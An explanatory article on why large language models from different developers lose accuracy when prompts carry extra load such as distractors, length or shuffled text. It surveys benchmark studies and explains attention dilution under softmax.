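# Why capacity-exhaustion failures recur across unrelated AI model families

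## Overload failures and what makes two models unrelated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a prompt. They often do worse at a task when the prompt also contains a lot of other material, even when the task is the same. Models from different companies show this same weakness, which is a little odd because the companies train their models separately.

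Irrelevant text in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, and text that resembles the problem can lower it further. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called CogLoadBench. In one problem, Julia starts with 195 scones, shares 5 packs of 7, gets 23 back and loses 5, which leaves 178. The prompt can also include nine similar problems, such as one in which Julia has 179 cookies, gets 80 more, gets rid of 34 and gets 33 back, but the question is only about the scones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 74.5 percent of such problems when each stood alone, 65 percent with nine dissimilar problems in the prompt, and 49.5 percent with nine similar ones. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost no accuracy in the same test, so the effect is common but not universal.

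A capacity-exhaustion failure is a drop in accuracy, or in trained safety behavior such as refusing harmful requests, when the demands around a task rise but the task itself stays the same. "Capacity" is a loose term here. Llama did not literally run out of room, since ten short problems come to roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and these models accept tens of thousands.

Load means whatever someone adds to, or changes around, the fixed task. The main kinds, with an example of each:

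- Distractors, meaning material that the correct answer does not need: the cookies beside the scones.
- Length: a question about one scientific paper, with six other papers in the same prompt.
- Extra instructions: repeat the words "tiger, red, July" after answering.
- A second task: count how often the word "the" appears while solving the problem.
- Scrambled order: the same sentences about the scones, shuffled in among sentences about other things.
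- Vague wording: "the first person mentioned" in place of a name.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy fell dramatically. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems with precisely controlled distractors. The distractors made models worse at both choosing reasoning steps and doing the arithmetic within them. Training on strong distractors improved performance, even on kinds of problem outside the training set, so the weakness is probably not a hard limit, or at least not only that.

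### A vocabulary from psychology

Much of this research uses terms from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller proposed in 1988 to explain why some teaching methods work badly. Clark and Kimmons write in *Cognitive Load Theory* that human working memory holds only a little at a time, and that two sources of load take up this limited space. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the task itself, so a long multi-step problem has more of it than adding two numbers. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented, for example with poor organization or irrelevant detail.

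Capacity-exhaustion failures concern extraneous load, which takes some care to distinguish from the demands of the task itself. Added length counts as extraneous load here only if the question and its answer stay the same. *CogniLoad*, by Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, uses logic puzzles with separate controls for difficulty, length and the share of distractors. Its longer puzzles contain more changes for the model to track, so their extra length is part of the task. When a model gets seven scientific papers and a question about one of them, the other six are extraneous load because they don't change the question or its answer.

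The human analogy describes the failures but does not prove a shared mechanism, because two systems can fail under load for different reasons. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), which applies the theory to groups of cooperating models, treats the parallel with working memory as a design analogy and makes no claim about what happens inside a model. Gupta and colleagues also took their types of load from human experiments without assuming a common cause, and they have not yet run the matching test on people.

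### How a model works and how developers train it

Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in turn, so that "bank" gets different numbers when it means a river bank than when it means a savings bank.

Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes it as a matching process. For every token, the layer computes a query (what information to look for), a key (what information the token has) and a value (the information itself). The layer compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. Closer matches get higher weights, and the token's new list of numbers is a blend of all the values in proportion to their weights.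 For the question about Julia's scones, the sentences about scones should get high weights. The cookie sentences may also match too closely, because they have the same name and similar verbs.

After attention, a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

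A new transformer produces gibberish because its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. A pretraining run is one complete training of this kind, with its own random starting weights and its own order of data. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

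Next, in instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Safety tuning, the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is often mixed in with the rest.

The amount of data varies greatly between training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Preference training for the family's reasoning model used 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets.

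### What "unrelated" can mean

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude. Llama and Qwen are unrelated by that definition, though they have much in common.

The most obvious link between model families is their design. Ettinger and colleagues used a transformer based on the 2017 original, with changes to save computation. In three of every four layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Even their tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's. Some families depart further from the original. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens pair by pair. Such a hybrid can help test whether attention causes the failures.

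Most developers also start from the free archive of web pages kept by Common Crawl, a nonprofit. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Common Crawl supplied 85.3 percent of the text in Dolma, the public dataset behind the first Olmo models, according to Barolo. Developers filter the archive differently, and the overlap after filtering varies a lot. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured it for several public datasets. Two collections from independent teams shared 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish, while one pair of Arabic collections shared only 0.41 billion. Outsiders can't measure this overlap for Claude or GPT because their makers keep the detailed composition of the training data private.

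Text that models write for other models also makes it harder to tell whether two models are unrelated. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining collection for which the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing web pages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a dataset that NVIDIA had produced with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Olmo 3, from an American nonprofit, learned partly from the difference between two Chinese models, because Ettinger and colleagues had a large Qwen model write the good answers for its preference training and a tiny Qwen model write the bad ones.

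Some models don't fit neatly into one family. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used 800,000 samples from its R1 model to train existing Llama and Qwen models, a technique called distillation. The resulting models could be grouped with either DeepSeek's models or the ones they were built on. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looked for traces of R1 in two such Qwen-based models and twelve later models descended from them, and found them in all fourteen. Models with shared origins are not fully independent evidence, and eight of the 22 models that Kaiser and colleagues tested started from Qwen weights.

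Safety data is also shared, at least among open models. The 12,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3's preference training came from the public datasets CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by a different research group, reused Olmo 3's instruction and preference data, including more than 13,000 CoCoNot examples. How much the big commercial models use the same datasets is unknown.

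| Ingredient | What two families usually share | What they usually do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Transformer layers with attention | Size, layer details, tokenizer |
| Web text | Many Common Crawl pages | Filters, mixture, order of the data |
| Synthetic text | Some output from the same few models | Private in-house text |
| Later training | Methods; for open models, some public safety datasets | Private examples and each company's rules on refusal |
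| Weights | Nothing, unless one model started from the other | Random starting weights and pretraining run |

None of this means that the models are converging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared their writing on 25 measures and found similar content in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's outputs became more alike, but the models did not become more like one another. This finding concerns style and content, and models with distinct styles could still fail alike. The safest reading of "unrelated" is that different developers pretrained the two models in separate runs. That alone does not establish whether their failures are independent.

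### Failing equally often and failing on the same things

"Both models get worse" can describe two different situations. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 90 right, and they miss the same ten. Adding distractors then lowers each model's score to 70.

In one version, both models start missing the same 20 questions. They are now both wrong on 30, so a person who consults both gets at least one right answer on only 70. In the other version, each model starts missing a different 20, so both are wrong on only the original 10 and at least one is right on 90. The averages are the same in both versions, so a chart of average accuracy cannot distinguish them.

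Aggregate recurrence means that different models all get worse on average under the same load. Item-level recurrence means that they fail on the same individual inputs. Some overlap is expected by chance. If two models each lost 20 of the 90 questions at random, they would share four or five losses on average, so an overlap of twenty would need explaining but an overlap of five would not.

The same caution applies to real data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The errors of each pair of models had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These values are high partly because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they knew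 nothing about the subject. The study also did not vary load, so it is evidence about whether models make similar mistakes in general, not about whether crowding a prompt makes them fail together.

Still, its list of possible causes is a good one: overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture. Narrow the preference training to its safety part, add the inputs themselves, and there are four explanations for why capacity-exhaustion failures recur across families:

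- Shared architecture: transformers spread attention over everything in the prompt, so added text draws attention away from the relevant text in every family.
- Shared training data: models that learned from the same pages, and from each other's output, picked up the same habits and the same gaps.
- Shared safety tuning: developers teach refusal with similar methods and sometimes the same examples, so refusals weaken under similar conditions.
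- Hard inputs: some inputs are difficult for any solver, so even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on them.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and they do not all apply to the same failures. Safety tuning might account for a lapse in refusing harmful requests, but it does little to explain the failure on Julia's scones. The last explanation does not require the models to share any ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agree more in their errors, but it also notes that some questions may simply be harder than others.

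## What overload does to models from different developers

The four explanations are only worth comparing if models from different developers get worse under the same loads. Showing this requires a fixed task and a separate score for each model, because the average over five models can fall even when one or two of them don't get worse.

### Fixed problems, five kinds of load

CogLoadBench comes closest to this standard. Gupta and colleagues ran it on five open models from three developers: Alibaba's Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 8 and 14 billion weights), Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All of these are small by current standards. The benchmark has three sorts of task, with 200 problems for each condition:

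- Math problems, like the one about Julia's scones.
- Chain problems, in which one invented substance turns into another five times and the model must name the one at the start.
- Analogy problems, which pair words with short codes. If Nevada has the code "ho" and Las Vegas has "!ho", the rule is to put an exclamation mark in front, and the model must apply it to a new pair.

Scrambling the sentences hurt performance most in math. The models averaged 89.5 percent on prompts with ten problems when the sentences were in order. Shuffling the sentences within each problem lowered the average to 76.3 percent, and shuffling them across all ten problems lowered it to 55.1 percent. All three versions contained the same sentences, so added length can't explain the drop. In the published examples, each sentence keeps a label with its problem number, so a reader could still sort them by problem.

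The averages hide a good deal of variation between models. This table gives the percentage points of math accuracy that each model lost:

| Model | 49 extra problems | Similar instead of dissimilar distractors | Counting "the" on the side | Shuffle across problems | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 16.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
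| Qwen3 14B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 40.5 | 6.5 |

The individual scores have standard errors of roughly 1 to 3.5 points, so the smallest losses may be noise, but the losses from shuffling are far too large to be noise.

Four of the five models lost between 1 and 6 points of accuracy when asked to remember "tiger, red, July" while they did the math. The average is misleading here. It rose from 88.3 to 88.5 percent because Llama gained 14.5 points, which cancelled out the other models' losses. Llama also gained 11.5 points when it had to multiply 34 by 26 on the side. It's not obvious why extra work would help. Llama started at only 58.5 percent in this test, and the added instruction may have changed how it set out its answer, but that is a guess.

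On chain problems, models struggled instead when one name was replaced with "the latter". Average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 54.4 percent, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points. Similar distractors, which lowered accuracy in math, raised it on chain problems from 93.8 to 97.8 percent. The question in a chain problem names a substance that appears in only one chain, so the other chains are easy to rule out even when they look similar.

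Analogy scores fell furthest with extra distractors, from an average of 75.5 percent with none to 38.3 percent with 19. Swapping dissimilar distractors for similar ones lowered the average from 52.3 to 21.0 percent. The prompt lists three possible rules, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. All five models scored below that with similar distractors, which suggests they copied a rule from the wrong examples. However, these distractors use the same kind of word pair as the real examples, and it is hard to tell which examples the new pair belongs with. The load may have changed the task itself, so this is weaker evidence than the shuffled math.

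Gupta and colleagues then repeated part of the test with real documents and larger models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with an expert's answer. For a question about one passage of a legal contract, adding 49 passages from other contracts lowered GPT-5's score from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude's from 78.0 to 53.6. The Qwen3 models' scores fell by 29.1 and 26.4 points. For questions about a scientific paper, adding six other papers lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude by 13 to 15 points and those of the Qwen3 models by about 30. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models, but both were leading systems in 2025, so the decline is not limited to small models.

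### Looking for load inside the model

If every kind of load produced the same internal state, a single cause would look more likely. Gupta and colleagues built a relevant measure, the Extraneous Load Score. They ran each prompt through a model once, without letting it answer, and took 30 measurements of the numbers passing between its layers, such as their size and how much they changed from one layer to the next. They then trained a small network for each model to tell the loaded version of a problem from the plain one.

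On new problems, the network nearly always scored the loaded prompt higher than the plain one when the load was extra distractors, a second task or shuffled sentences. It did so about 92 percent of the time for similar distractors and 70 percent for vague wording, compared with 50 percent by chance. Making the arithmetic itself harder lowered accuracy by 16.9 points but barely changed the score, so the network was not simply detecting difficulty.

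It did much worse on kinds of load that were missing from its training. When trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth, it ranked prompts correctly 99 percent of the time for extra distractors, 75 percent for shuffled sentences, 58 percent for similar distractors, and slightly below 50 percent for second tasks and vague wording. So the 30 measurements contain no general sign of overload, and the five loads may well hurt a single model in more than one way.

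A high score also doesn't mean that the network has found what makes models fail, because a prompt with a block of extra instructions is easy to recognize whether or not the instructions do any harm. Gupta and colleagues tried to check this by pushing the internal numbers of two Qwen models away from the direction associated with load. Performance on the contracts and papers rose by 0.42 points on average. Extra documents had lowered the same models' performance by 14 to 29 points in comparable settings, so the intervention recovered very little of the loss.

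### How long a puzzle each model can handle

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on CogniLoad's logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a few people (for example, Brent has green socks and purple gloves) and then lists changes, such as that everyone in green socks now listens to electronic music. The model must apply the changes in order and then answer a question about one person.

The difficulty control runs from 1 to 10 and sets the number of people and attributes and how complicated each statement can be. Length is 20, 50, 100 or 250 statements. The share of statements that affect the person in the question can be set from 5 to 95 percent, and the rest are distractors.

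Length mattered most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1 fell from 89 percent at 20 statements to 66 percent at 50, while GPT-5 fell only from 100 to 98 percent. At 250 statements, GPT-5 (76 percent) and OpenAI's o3 (68 percent) were the only models above 50 percent.

To compare models, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a curve to each one's results. With p for the chance of a correct answer, d for difficulty and N for the number of statements, the curve is

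log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d + c·log₁₀(N) + a U-shaped term for the share of relevant statements.

The left side is zero when p is 50 percent, so setting it to zero, with difficulty and relevance at their averages, gives the number of statements at which a model should get half its puzzles right. The slope, c, is −5.11 for GPT-5, so each doubling of length divides the odds of a correct answer by about 4.7.

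| Model | Developer | Statements at 50 percent accuracy | Each doubling of length divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 383 | 4.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 357 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 153 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | DeepSeek | 105 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1 output | Meta and DeepSeek | 70 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 54 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 52 | 2.7 |
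| EXAONE Deep 32B | LG | 14 | 1.6 |

The thresholds above 250 and below 20 are extrapolations, because no puzzle was that long or that short. Gemini's steep slope is partly due to the test's token limit. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them. When the Qwen and Llama models in the table failed, they mostly gave a properly formed answer with the wrong final value, as if they had lost track of a change.

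The distractor results are harder to interpret. Most models did worst when about 25 to 50 percent of the statements were relevant, and better when the share was lower or higher. The total length stays fixed, so adding distractors also removes relevant changes. A 100-statement puzzle with 5 percent relevant statements has only five that matter, so better scores there don't show that a large number of distractors is harmless. CogniLoad is good evidence that families differ in how much they can handle, but it does not isolate the effect of distractors as CogLoadBench does.

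### Naming colors in a long list

In the Stroop test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, people see color words printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink and ignore the word. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) describes a version for language models. It was presented at a neuroscience conference, and PNAS Nexus published the full study in 2026. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of word lists and asked for the colors.

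GPT-4o correctly named 91 percent of the mismatched colors in lists of five words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy fell later. At 20 words, Claude scored 76 percent and GPT-4o 22 percent, according to the paper's figures in TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. At 40 words, Claude scored 24 percent. People stay at around 95 percent even in very long tests.

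Longer lists have more items to name, so controls are needed to check whether length alone causes the failure. The models stayed nearly perfect when they had to read the words and ignore the colors (paper abstract in Neuroscience News, *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*), and when they had to name the colors of strings of X's (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*). So they could identify the colors and get through a long list. Matching words caused only a modest dip at 40 items (heise, *Stroop effect*). Accuracy collapsed when a long list also had words that conflicted with their colors. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero.

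Models made errors even when they knew about the test. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten words with no instructions and recognized the Stroop test, but still got three of the ten colors wrong.

Both main models are now old, but in September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current then, and found only slight improvements. Models that wrote and ran a program to read the colors tended to solve the task perfectly, although the researchers regard this as a way around the test. The abstract calls transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long inputs. Patel was more cautious, telling Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists. The results fit that view better than a fixed limit,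 since Claude began to fail somewhere between 20 and 40 words and GPT-4o was already failing at ten.

### Agents and the number of steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools, where later steps depend on earlier ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models as agents. In the most realistic task, the agent follows a hidden chain of locations and must inspect each one to find the next.

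Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on two-step chains. On sixteen-step chains, no model succeeded more than a third of the time, and four always failed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 100 percent at two steps to 47 percent at four and zero at eight, while Qwen2.5 72B was still at 87 percent at eight steps and then dropped to 13 percent. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on 15 attempts, and small gaps between models mean little. Most of the models were small or had been superseded by the time the study came out. The three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are low-cost versions and were never their developers' best.

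When steps depend on each other, longer tasks are harder, so some decline is unavoidable even without overload. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, it completes H steps with probability r^H. At 95 percent per step, that is 90 percent for two steps but only 44 percent for sixteen. Mittal compared this rule with two other curves, and it fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

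The hidden-chain results fall faster than the rule r^H predicts. Under that rule, success at sixteen steps should be the square of success at eight, so Qwen2.5 72B should have dropped from 87 percent to about 76. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. This looks like growing strain, but agents rarely recover from early mistakes, so later steps may be wrong only because they build on those mistakes.

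Mittal's other comparison separates the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. It uses three simpler tasks, such as updating account balances, in which the instructions arrive one at a time. Agents carried out the same number of operations with their full history, with a shortened history plus a summary of the current state, or with all the instructions in a single prompt. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent. The decline was steeper with the shortened history, where each doubling cut the odds by about half. With the single prompt, success started lower but declined at roughly the same rate as with the full history.

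Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than context length, drives the decline. The comparison supports the claim about steps better than the claim about context length, because shortening the history removed the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed, not distractors. The result is a good reason not to cut an agent's history carelessly, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that irrelevant contract passages make GPT-5 and Claude perform worse.

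### Common direction, different breaking points

Accuracy fell under load in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and LG. Some of the exceptions are models that had little or no accuracy to lose. The smallest model Mittal tested, Llama 3.2 1B, failed every hidden chain, even those with two steps. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) found that two small models scored zero on multi-step questions before any load was added, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 85 percent and declined as irrelevant text built up. A few models did withstand load, including Qwen3 14B, which was almost unaffected by 49 extra math problems.

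A model's developer is a poor predictor of where its decline starts or how steep it is. In that same test, Qwen3 4B lost 16.5 points, Google's Gemma lost 11, and Qwen3 14B lost 1.5, so the two Qwen3 models differed more from each other than either did from Gemma.

The most harmful load depends on the task. In math, shuffling across problems hurt all five CogLoadBench models most. On chain problems, vague wording hurt four of them most, while vague wording and 49 extra chains hurt Gemma about equally. On the analogy task, extra distractors hurt Llama and Gemma most, while shuffling or similar distractors hurt the Qwen models most. Which models lose the most also depends on the material. Extra questions about other contract passages lowered GPT-5's score by 5 points and the two Qwen models' scores by about 17 each, but with scientific papers GPT-5 lost 13 points and the Qwen models about 6.

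## The view that attention itself is the cause

If many model families have the same weakness, the simplest explanation is a part they all share. Attention is the obvious candidate because each attention head has a fixed amount of weight to divide among everything in the prompt.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Each attention layer contains several heads, which match queries with keys in parallel. A head gives every token it can see a score, s, for the closeness of the match, and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

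weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

Suppose one relevant token scores g points higher than each of N other tokens, which all have the same score. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. So it does no harm to call the others' score zero. Each of them then adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, and the relevant token's share is

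e^g / (e^g + N)

This share shrinks as N grows, which is what attention dilution means.

| Competing tokens (N) | Share if g = 8 | Share if g = 10 | Share if g = 12 | g needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| 32,000 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 13.8 |

The last column comes from setting the share to one half, which gives e^g = N, or g = ln N. The logarithm grows slowly, so a much longer prompt requires only a slightly better match. Each doubling of N raises the required advantage by 0.69 points. But if the advantage stays fixed, the share falls toward zero as N grows.

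The table also helps explain why model families break at such different points, which seems to count against this view. An advantage of 8 keeps half the attention on the relevant token up to about 3,000 competitors, and an advantage of 12 does so up to about 163,000. Two models could therefore have the same weakness and perform very differently in a test at 32,000 tokens.

In this formula, similar text reduces the relevant token's share much more than unrelated text does. With g = 10, it takes about 22,000 ordinary tokens to halve that share, but only one token that matches the query as well as the relevant one. So nine problems about Julia's cookies could reduce the share more than many pages about something else.

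### A theorem about bounded scores

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a model can't avoid dilution indefinitely by learning better matches. They assume that all scores lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, which differ by δ. At softmax's usual setting, the weight of any token in a prompt of n tokens then lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. The upper limit comes from giving one token the highest possible score and assuming the lowest possible score for every term in the sum that softmax divides by. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every token's weight goes to zero as the prompt grows.

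Their main theorem shows that ordinary transformers satisfy this assumption. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the numbers that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Attention only takes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the values being averaged, and the small networks between attention steps turn a bounded range into another bounded range. The attention scores therefore stay within fixed limits however long the prompt gets. As the prompt grows, the largest share of attention that any token can get from a head that looks at the whole prompt approaches zero.

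Veličković and colleagues also showed the effect in a tiny model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head focused on the largest item. As they kept doubling the number of items, its attention spread out until it was close to uniform.

The theorem doesn't give a length at which real models should fail, and that length depends heavily on δ, the spread between a head's highest and lowest attention scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models, using about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a spread of 5.8, a head can give one token among 4,000 at most about 8 percent of its attention. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, enough for one token to hold half the attention among 2.6 million. In the larger model it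 was 32.7, enough for one token to hold half among over 100 trillion. These are best cases because they assume that every competing token has the minimum score, and most score higher. Still, a model may need only a few heads with wide spreads to find a fact, and for those heads the theorem alone is no reason to expect trouble at 32,000 tokens.

A model can't simply sharpen all its heads, because sharper attention requires a wider spread of scores, which in turn requires larger weights. Veličković and colleagues warn that forcing weights to grow encourages overfitting and makes the wrong item more likely to get the top score, in which case sharper attention doesn't help. Training therefore partly determines how sharp the heads become, even though the need for sharpness comes from the design.

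### Finding one document among ten thousand

The best direct evidence for dilution comes from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They built BlockSearch, a small model based on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. Its prompt contains documents, each labeled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question. The model must reply with the code of the document that best answers the question. Gollapudi and colleagues trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

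They then split the attention output of layer 19, where the first digit of the model's answer becomes fixed, into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. The table shows results for MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions and passages. Recall is the percentage of questions for which a system picks the right document.

| Documents | Right document's share of attention output | Recall of BlockSearch | Recall with two changes to attention | Recall of a conventional search model |
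|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

The total size of the layer's output fell by only about 36 percent between the smallest and largest collections. So the layer was still passing on plenty of information, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents. As the collection grew, some heads could still find the right document for a while. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked it first for 33 percent of questions, although the model named it for only 18.8 percent.

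Gollapudi and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing the attention, which makes this more than a correlation. One change multiplies every score by s·log N, where N is the number of documents and s is an adjustable number. If the right document scores Δ above a typical competitor, its share of attention becomes roughly 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which no longer shrinks as N grows, as long as sΔ is above 1. The advantage now grows with ln N, as the dilution formula requires. This change alone raised recall at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 percent. The other change uses the scores at layer 16 to pick 256 documents and hides the rest from later layers. Together, the two changes raised recall to 20.0 percent.

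A third change helped much less. It added a learned constant to the softmax denominator so that heads with no good match could pass on less. Recall rose only to 2.5 percent, as one would expect if the problem is a sum that keeps growing with N. So not just any change to attention would have worked.

However, the last column of the table suggests that dilution explains only part of the fall on MS MARCO. The conventional search model comes from the same Qwen3 base and training data, but it compares the question with each document separately, so the documents never compete inside a softmax. Its score also fell, from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately included up to 24 near misses for each question, and finding the right document among thousands of near misses is a harder task. Dilution can explain the gap between 0.2 and 20.2 percent, but probably not the much larger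 drop that both systems share.

Results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on more than one article, give the attention view more support. With 10,000 documents, the conventional model found the right one 79.5 percent of the time, while BlockSearch found it 0.5 percent of the time. Hiding all but 256 documents raised BlockSearch's rate to 78.5 percent.

Accuracy also depends less on attention share than one might expect. With 2,500 documents, the right document's share of the output had already fallen to 0.19, but BlockSearch was only 9 points behind the conventional model. At 10,000 documents, scaling the scores by log N raised the right document's share of layer 19's attention from 0.18 percent to just 1.9 percent, which is apparently often enough.

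The advantage g also doesn't stay fixed in practice. The right document's own score fell as the collection grew. BlockSearch encodes each document separately, so a document's keys don't depend on how many others there are. The change must come from the question's representation, which has already taken in information from other documents in earlier layers. Dilution in one layer probably makes the matching worse in the next, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

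Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version built from a different model family, Hugging Face's small SmolLM2. The right document's share of attention fell from 0.64 to zero. Recall for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which they had not trained for the task, fell from 95.0 percent with 500 documents to 16.2 percent with 10,000. The decline is similar, but nobody outside Google can check whether the model's attention behaved the same way.

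### Neutral filler and rival statements

If dilution comes from the number of tokens alone, any filler should do some harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tests this on five open models from four families, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. The rest of the prompt is either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences in the same format as the one with the answer, such as a code for another noun.

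Neutral filler barely affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model tested most fully at long lengths, stayed between 96 and 100 percent up to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models were similarly unaffected up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo 2 1B, which fell to 91 percent at about 2,000. When Liu filled the same space with sentences formatted like the evidence, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

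Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received, using the eight heads in each model that focused on it most in a short prompt. With competing sentences in the prompt, the evidence's share of attention fell from 51–77 percent to 17–31 percent. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in how much the correct code's probability fell, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2 to 8 percent.

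This challenges the idea that length itself uses up attention, but it fits the softmax formula well, because neutral tokens with very low scores add little to the sum, while close matches add a lot. Liu found that Qwen2.5 1.5B lost almost no performance until attention on the evidence fell to about 35 percent, and that below this threshold its performance dropped steeply. That would explain why a model can seem fine as a prompt gets more crowded and then fail suddenly.

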